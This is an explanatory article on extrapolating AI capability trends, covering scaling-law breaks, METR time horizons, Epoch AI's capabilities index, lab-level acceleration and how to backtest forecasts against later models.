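Waiting for one small model from the new family can greatly reduce the forecast's uncertainty. Part of what the formula counts as noise between a lab's runs comes from the recipe, and models in one family share most of their recipe. Suppose the family accounts for 0.64 of the noise variance of 1, and the individual model for the other 0.36. The table shows how one earlier model would then change the uncertainty, with the central forecast held at 80% for comparison.

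| Earlier model from the new family | Standard deviation in logits | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 29% to 97% |
| 10,000 times less compute than the target | 1.12 | 39% to 96% |
| 100 times less compute | 0.92 | 47% to 95% |
| 10 times less compute | 0.85 | 50% to 94% |

An earlier model from the same lab but a different family would be much less useful. If it used 10,000 times less compute than the target, it would lower the standard deviation only to 1.36.

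Once a small model exists, the forecaster can take the level from that model and the slope from other labs. The forecast is the small model's score in logits plus the average gain for the extra compute. When the small model has 100 times less compute than the target, the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.94, almost the same as the 0.92 from the full multilevel model. This method also avoids the bias that arises when frontier labs have unusually high levels. The slope may still not fit the new lab or family. Choshen and colleagues found that size constants taken from other models worked well for OLMO and badly for OPT.

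A lab can also use the early part of the large run to forecast the rest. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network, NeuNeu, on 144 training runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. It takes the model's scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model assigns to individual words, and predicts the later scores. On ten benchmarks, its average error was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curves. A version that used only the early scores had an error of 2.1. An older network for general learning curves also used the early scores but had an error of 3.1, so those scores don't fully explain NeuNeu's accuracy.

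NeuNeu also predicts its own intervals. In training, the penalty for setting the upper limit too low is nine times the penalty for setting it too high by the same amount, which pushes the limit toward the 90th percentile. The penalties are reversed for the lower limit, which pushes it toward the 10th. The intervals contained 77.6% of outcomes, close to the intended 80%, but an overall rate can conceal worse coverage for unfamiliar families. The method also needs scores from a run already in progress. Outsiders rarely have these scores, and a lab can't get them before deciding whether to start the run.

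## Growth curves that change slope or shape

Even a forecast that starts from a new model's own early scores assumes that the curve will continue as before. Three kinds of change can make that assumption wrong. A better recipe can raise scores by the same number of logits at every scale, which changes the level a. A recipe can also change how much scores rise with each tenfold increase in compute, which is the slope b. Finally, labs can start using compute that the recorded figure leaves out, such as for reinforcement learning (training on a model's own attempts at tasks) or longer reasoning when a model answers, so that the same recorded figure represents more actual compute than it used to.

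| Change | Can a constant for the lab or date absorb it? |
|---|---|
| Level | Yes, with a date constant if all labs change together, or a separate constant for each lab and period if they don't |
| Slope | Only near the average compute of the models in the fit |
| Meaning of compute | Only while the omitted compute stays in proportion to the recorded compute |

Suppose a new recipe has a slope of 1.0 logits per tenfold increase in compute instead of 0.8, matches the old recipe at 10^22 FLOP, and has been used only in models trained with about 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who keeps the slope at 0.8 and adds a constant for the new period will estimate that constant as 0.6 logits and fit the data perfectly. At 10^27 FLOP, the forecast will be 0.4 logits too low.

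Omitting some compute doesn't distort the shape of a growth curve if the omitted amount is always the same multiple of the recorded amount, say nine times, because every point then moves sideways by the same distance on a logarithmic axis. The shape can change if that proportion changes. A lab that uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining (the initial training on text) can increase its reinforcement learning compute 100-fold while only about doubling its total. A second 100-fold increase would multiply the total by about 50. If scores rise with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, they will climb quickly at first, then slow to the pace at which the lab can increase its total compute.

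### Scaling laws with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation for curves whose slope changes. With a single break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the loss or error rate, x is the quantity that grows (such as compute), a is the floor and b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, y − a follows a line of slope −c₀ when x is well below the break at d, and a line of slope −(c₀ + c₁) when x is well above it. The constant f sets how gradually the slope changes. Each further break adds three constants.

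In the 2022 tests, the broken power law extrapolated better than all four simpler equations on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. In most of these tests, though, the fitted points covered the region around a break. Caballero and colleagues note that with enough segments the equation can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that the breaks are real. Results from other groups are mixed. Lee and colleagues found that the broken power law did worse than an ordinary power law on language-model curves.

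The equation also shows why analysts cannot detect a break from runs below it. With c₁ = 0.1 and f = 0.25, the last factor changes the avoidable loss by less than 0.001% at a tenth of d but lowers it by 37% at 100 times d. An analyst whose largest run is at a tenth of d would see a perfect power law and could not tell where the break is or whether there is one. A more gradual break affects the loss earlier, but even with f = 1 the effect at a tenth of d is only about 1%, while changing the random seed can move the loss by up to 4%.

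*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini et al., 2026) extended the equation to several inputs at once. With N parameters and D tokens, a break can occur where N^p · D^q reaches a threshold, for some exponents p and q. A lab that trains on more tokens per parameter would then reach the same break at a different model size. Other terms represent overfitting, badly chosen training settings, and the limit that one scarce input places on performance.

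On held-out runs from the Chinchilla project, the unified law had a typical error of 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla law. On runs with repeated data, its error was 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the Muennighoff equation. Three simplified versions of the law are just as flexible in principle but usually extrapolated less well, so the improvement seems to come from the full law's restrictions on the curve's shape.

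The 2026 paper also tested the limits of prediction by training a small network to learn which 4 of 40 binary digits determine an answer. On this task, a network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. The unified law predicted the later results accurately, but each data point was an average over more than 100 random seeds, and no lab will train its largest model that many times. Caballero and colleagues then simulated the same curve without noise. Even then, they could extrapolate past a break only when the fitted points came close enough to it, so averaging over more seeds can't remove that limit.

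### Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

A better algorithm can also make the curve steeper. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of language model on the same web text: a modern transformer, a transformer approximating the 2017 designs, with four later improvements reversed, and an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted the remainder to a power of compute. The last column below follows from the fitted exponents.

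| Model | Exponent | Growth in the modern transformer's compute advantage when this model's compute rises a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | −0.093 | |
| 2017-style transformer | −0.089 | 1.8-fold |
| LSTM | −0.067 | 48-fold |

The four improvements to the transformer mostly changed the level of its scaling curve, while the move from LSTMs to transformers changed the slope. Within the range of the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to bring the loss to 3.4 above the floor and 29 times to bring it to 2.5 above, so the efficiency multiplier depends on the target loss.

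Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training budget that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, and estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM. The move to transformers and the better balance of parameters and data in the Chinchilla work, which both help more at larger scales, accounted for 88% of that gain on a log scale. At small scales, the combined gain from all the changes they tested was less than a factor of 10. The 3,360-fold estimate is very uncertain because the models had at most 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% would lower the estimate to 485 or raise it to 35,860, depending on the direction of the change.

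Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If a new algorithm has a steeper scaling curve, its advantage grows with compute, but in a regression with one slope and a constant for each date, that gain appears as an effect of time. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who projected the 63% rate forward while assuming that compute would stop growing would be counting on gains that need more compute.

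These experiments are weaker evidence that today's labs have different slopes, because nearly all of those labs use transformers, and the 2017-style transformer scaled almost as well as the modern one. Training data is a more likely source of non-parallel curves, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, since they used the same text throughout. They also tested no innovations from after 2023, which leaves out reasoning models.

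### How the starting date changes METR's trend

Forecasts by date are especially sensitive to changes in slope because the analyst must choose where the trend begins. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR repeated the calculation in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The last column below shows each of the new rates projected two years forward from Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was then 5 hours 20 minutes.

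| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon two years after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1,600 hours |

The choice of starting date changes the forecast from under two weeks of full-time work to about 40 weeks.

The slope also depends on the set of tasks. With the new tasks, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The trend since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. METR's March 2026 correction, which came after this table,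 lowered the horizons of recent models, so the doubling time of 89 days is probably a little too short.

A single jump can also distort a growth rate measured over a short window. Suppose the horizon doubles every 196 days, but one new method multiplies it by ten partway through a two-year window. The doubling time measured from end to end would be 104 days, even though the rate was the same before and after the jump. The move to reasoning models may have been partly such a jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that it was worth about ten times the pretraining compute.

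Newer time-horizon estimates have not settled whether growth has accelerated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Timothy B. Lee had already pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

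### Epoch AI's index and the 2024 break

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a much wider range of tests. Like the reanalysis of METR's data, it uses an item response model, but it places models on one scale with whole benchmarks instead of tasks. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Two benchmarks can be linked through models tested on both. If several models score near 90% on an old benchmark and near 10% on a new one, the new one must be much harder, and later models tested only on the new one can be compared with earlier models tested only on the old one.

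Epoch AI currently reports the index for 264 models and leaves out any with fewer than four scores. The links between old and new benchmarks can be weak where few models have informative scores on both. An error in the slopes of the new benchmarks would then stretch or compress the recent part of the scale, which would look like a change in the rate of progress. The index also includes METR's time horizons, so it is not fully independent evidence about METR's trend.

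Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The rate was about 15 points a year after that date, which implies about 8 points a year before it. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index shows one change of slope followed by a fairly steady pace. The earlier slope is less certain because the index excludes models from before 2023, which leaves only about 15 months of releases before the change.

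Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves on four measures of progress. Three of the measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of faster growth than a single straight line from 2023 would give. The best description was a separate line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves fitted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

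### Four growth shapes that fit the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how much the choice of curve can matter by fitting four shapes to the growth of ability over time, using METR's tasks and models from January 2026. Linear growth in ability makes the time horizon grow exponentially, with a doubling time of about 4.3 months in this analysis. Quadratic growth makes the doubling time shrink. A power law allows growth faster or slower than linear, and a saturating curve levels off.

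All four were about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit. The table gives the average date at which each reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. The post uses 125 years because that horizon plays a role in the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
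| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three shapes give dates that differ by at most ten months for the nearer threshold and by more than two and a half years for the further one. The intervals are too narrow even if the shape is right, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. It also includes a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed the prior for that date, so they provide little evidence about it.

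A METR employee objected that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of the shapes. The author then added the older models and found that the shapes still fitted about equally well. But the longer series had a visible kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve followed the kink closely.

METR extrapolates an exponential, which it found fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects S-curves because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence against a ceiling.

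### Faster labs or a new leader

All these trends combine results from different labs, so a change of slope may only mean that a different lab has taken the lead. Suppose lab A starts 2023 at 130 points on a capability index and gains 8 points a year, while lab B starts at 120 and gains 15. Lab B overtakes lab A in mid-2024, and the best score then rises almost 90% faster than before, even though neither lab has changed its pace.

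To test for this, an analyst can fit a break with separate terms for each lab:

y_ij = a_j + b_j · t_ij + c · max(0, t_ij − T) + e_ij

Here y_ij is the score or log horizon of model i from lab j, t_ij is its release date, and T is the date of the suspected break. The constants a_j and b_j are the lab's own level and rate of progress, and c is the change in rate that all labs share after T. The analyst fits the equation once with a and b common to all labs, and again with separate values for each lab. If c is about the same in both fits, the labs themselves sped up. If c falls toward zero in the second fit, the apparent speed-up came from a change in which labs were leading. The second fit needs separate rates as well as separate levels because labs A and B progress at different rates.

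The data must include each lab's models from both sides of T, even those that never led. If lab A set all the records before T and lab B set all of them after it, a regression on record-setting models alone could not separate the break from the change of lab. An analyst who picks T because it gives the best fit also needs a stricter significance test, since some date will always look like a break. With so few labs, it makes sense to shrink the rates b_j toward their average.

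METR's January figures allow a crude version of the test within OpenAI. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, then to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Even using the ends of the three confidence intervals least favourable to acceleration, the horizon grew about 6-fold in the first 14 months and 12-fold in the next 15. Because all three models come from OpenAI, a change of leading lab cannot explain the acceleration.

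It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's change was a jump or a new slope. The horizon doubled about every 83 days between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but about every 137 days between o3 and GPT-5, which are both reasoning models. The slower rate between the two reasoning models would fit a one-off gain from the first reasoning models, but the uncertainty intervals for o3 and GPT-5 overlap heavily.

### Whether growth is still speeding up

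There is good evidence that progress has been faster since 2024 than in the years before, but whether it has sped up again is more disputed.

The faster growth may be a temporary burst that came from labs expanding expensive new methods from a very small base. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, points out that the 2024 change in Epoch AI's index came at least 18 months before coding models could have helped researchers much, so AI assistance is unlikely to have caused it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, cautions that one strong result might come from a rise in training compute that labs can't sustain.

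Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI. It finds that the length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would imply. Horizons on messy work could be lower than on benchmarks and still grow at the same rate, but slower growth would mean that the benchmark trend doesn't carry over to such work. The data cover only four months at one lab, which is a short period for drawing that conclusion.

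The best evidence for a second acceleration also comes from one lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including unreleased models' scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the capabilities index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered that share very uncertain.

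All the models come from Anthropic, so a change in the leading lab cannot explain this result. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Allowing for such problems, METR puts the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3.

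Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year is consistent with this finding. Its index covers public models, and its frontier follows whichever lab is ahead, so one lab can speed up internally without changing the public trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the growth rate. He argues that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included.

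The three newest unreleased Anthropic models do not seem to be enough evidence of a lasting change in slope. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, and models trained so close together at one lab probably share much of their data and methods. One unusually good training recipe could have improved all three. If so, Anthropic's later models should improve at about the old rate from a higher level, whereas with a lasting change in slope they would keep moving further above the old trend.

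## Checking forecasts against models released later

Only later models can show whether Anthropic's improvement will last. A forecaster who can't wait for them can run a backtest by hiding part of the existing record, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. The hidden part should differ from the rest in the same way that the forecast's target differs from the existing record.

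| Forecast | Results to hide | Source of error the test captures |
|---|---|---|
| A larger run of one recipe | The runs with the most compute | The equation's behaviour beyond the data |
| A model from a new family or lab | Every model from one family or lab at a time | Differences between families or labs |
| The best model at a future date | Everything released after a cut-off date | Changes in methods, budgets and leading labs |

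Many analysts hide a random share of the rows instead, which usually makes forecasts look too accurate. Suppose a leaderboard has four fine-tunes of one base model, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and a random split hides one of them. A regression with an intercept for each base model can estimate the shared error from the other three. Even if the fitted curve is exactly right, the regression's typical error on the hidden fine-tune will be only about half its error on a new base model.

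A pooled curve gains much less from such near-copies, because its two constants can't describe individual base models. A random split can therefore favour a flexible method that would do worse on new models. Similarly, METR left out whole families of tasks in its March 2026 tests because one task can reveal a lot about another in the same family.

Models released after a cut-off date all share whatever changed after it, so testing a forecast on twenty of them provides much less evidence than twenty independent tests. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates helps, but less so when the test periods overlap, as they often do.

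### Error, bias and coverage

A backtest should report the typical size of the errors, their signed average, and the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. The signed average measures bias. A forecaster who is always 5 points too low has the same typical error as one who is 5 points too low half the time and 5 points too high the other half, but only the first can improve by adding 5 points to the next forecast.

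Coverage means little unless the interval widths are also reported, since a very wide interval will contain almost any outcome. The errors should also be compared with those of a baseline, such as the assumption that the next model will only match the best one so far. Even a method with small errors adds nothing if it can't beat that baseline.

### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of predicting the best models' scores. Two predict the score directly from training compute or release date with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it to a score with an S-shaped curve.

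One of the general measures is PC-1, Ruan and colleagues' single combined benchmark score. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues adjust compute using the same Chinchilla-based method as Owen, to account for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text.

The straight lines are fit only to frontier models, meaning models that no earlier model (or none with less compute) has beaten. The second curve is fit to all the models, on the assumption that equally capable models get the same score whether or not they are at the frontier.

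The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They recalculated PC-1 each time from the earlier data alone, leaving out the benchmark they were predicting. The table gives root-mean-square errors for frontier models, in percentage points.

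| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best results here but was the worst of four predictors in a separate test on all models, with an error of 14.6 points compared with 10.2 for compute. Labs release weak models alongside strong ones, so the date is not very informative about an ordinary model. At the frontier, the date reflects both growth in compute and better methods.

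The ranking of the routes is uncertain because few models in each group were at the frontier. Some test periods were as short as two months, while the published forecasts extended almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. The six benchmarks tested question answering and instruction following, whereas the forecasts were for agents.

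### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because labs rarely disclose compute and nearly all leading models have an Elo rating. They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, using a simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages. A second forecast also included the best public results, many of which came from much more elaborate scaffolds. For RE-Bench, they used METR's scores for eight models.

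| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, January 2026 | Best public agents, January 2026 | Milestone, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the expert baseline, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The milestones for the first two benchmarks apply to the best public agents. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, so an outcome inside it would be weak evidence for the method.

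Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. The forecast of 87% was about 6 points above that score, a smaller error than the 9.5 points typical of this route in the backtest. The overestimate is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues expected reasoning models to make their forecasts too low.

The mixture of scaffolds may have contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. If developers had put the most work into scaffolds for the strongest models, a curve fitted to all the results would rise too steeply, because some of the improvement would have come from the scaffolds. Anthropic's score can't be used to test the 54% forecast. That would require running the newer model in the original scaffold with the same limits.

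Faults in the benchmark add more uncertainty. A model's score could be too high if it saw the solutions in training, since the problems come from public software projects, or too low if the tests reject correct solutions. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect agent would score 100%. If faulty tests made a tenth of the problems impossible to pass, scaling their forecast to a 90% ceiling would reduce it from 87% to 78%, turning the 6-point overestimate into a small underestimate.

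On Cybench, the two forecasts are only 11 points apart, probably because few people had yet tried to improve agents for it. A later score above 66% could therefore come from better scaffolds without any unexpected progress in the models.

Progress on RE-Bench seems to have been faster than the forecast. In METR's March 2026 data, Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 40% of attempts, averaged over five tasks, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rarely failed on the four that Opus 4.5 had not mastered. However, METR counts an attempt as a pass when the agent reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, which is not the same as an average score of 1. The results suggest that models approached expert level well before December 2026, but we can't tell from them how far off the forecast was.

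### METR's 2025 trend, one year later

METR's time horizon allows a similar check. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes, and 346 days later Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The table projects the horizon forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several growth rates.

| Doubling time | Models behind the estimate | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
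|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 166 days | The same models, fast end of the interval | 4.2 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 only | 5.4 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, as estimated in January 2026 | 14.8 hours |

METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, nearly four times the central forecast. The interval for the 2025 trend did not account for this gap because it reflected uncertainty about the past rate but not the possibility that the rate would change. The 89-day rate comes much closer, but METR estimated it after most of the growth had happened, so it describes that growth rather than predicting it.

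The forecast error depends on the starting model. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and doubling that every 207 days gives 4.9 hours for Opus 4.6. But o3 was already well above the long-run trend, so a forecast that starts from it already includes some of the faster growth.

METR also changed its tasks and its estimation method during the year. Aigazine reported a first estimate of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours after METR corrected its method. With only private tasks and a correction for errors in task length, the estimate falls to a little over 5 hours. Measured against that figure, the forecast from o3 would have almost no error. The 2025 trend was probably too slow, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish that it was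 off by a factor of four.

### Later measurements and a forecast that changed within weeks

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The leading model then had a horizon of about 5 hours. When the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, she judged her forecast much too low and raised it to over 100 hours. She based the new forecast partly on reports of agents completing well-specified software projects that would take people weeks or months.

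Few later measurements can test either forecast. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, but lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. It warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, this is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her revised figure.

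The same result gives a rough test of the doubling times METR published in January 2026, because none of them was estimated using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model 283 days after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR then put at 5 hours 20 minutes. Over that period, a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of about 15 hours, 131 days gives 24 and 89 days gives 48. The 89-day doubling time therefore came closest to the GPT-6 Astra result. That result is one rounded, second-hand figure from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't establish a precise rate.

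Forecasts for other kinds of work need their own tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. That implies that the length of task agents can complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's 2025 trend if the mix of tasks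 stayed similar. Naam found slower growth over a shorter period and at an 80% success rate. Agents in October still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the length of task they can handle is much lower than on METR's tasks. Extrapolating a benchmark trend could therefore predict the rate of improvement at OpenAI fairly well and still greatly overstate the length of task its agents can handle.

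### Questions for a published extrapolation

- How many separate base models and labs are in the data? The 770 leaderboard entries in Mertens and colleagues' data came from only 211 base models.
- What did the test hide? A random split can halve the apparent error when near-copies remain in the fit.
- Did the test look as far ahead as the forecast? Pimpale and colleagues tested some predictions over two months and then forecast almost a year ahead.
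- Did the agent software stay the same? A change of scaffold moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified.
- How much does the answer change with another starting model or period? For Opus 4.6, the forecasts above run from 3.2 to 14.8 hours.
- Does the interval allow for a change in the rate of progress? The interval for METR's 2025 trend did not, and the measured horizon was far outside it.
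- Can the benchmark measure the predicted result? Cotra's revised forecast was for more than 100 hours, but METR's suite at the time had no task longer than 30.
- Which evidence is missing? Examples are the compute of closed models and the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, though METR could say where its conclusions depended on it.
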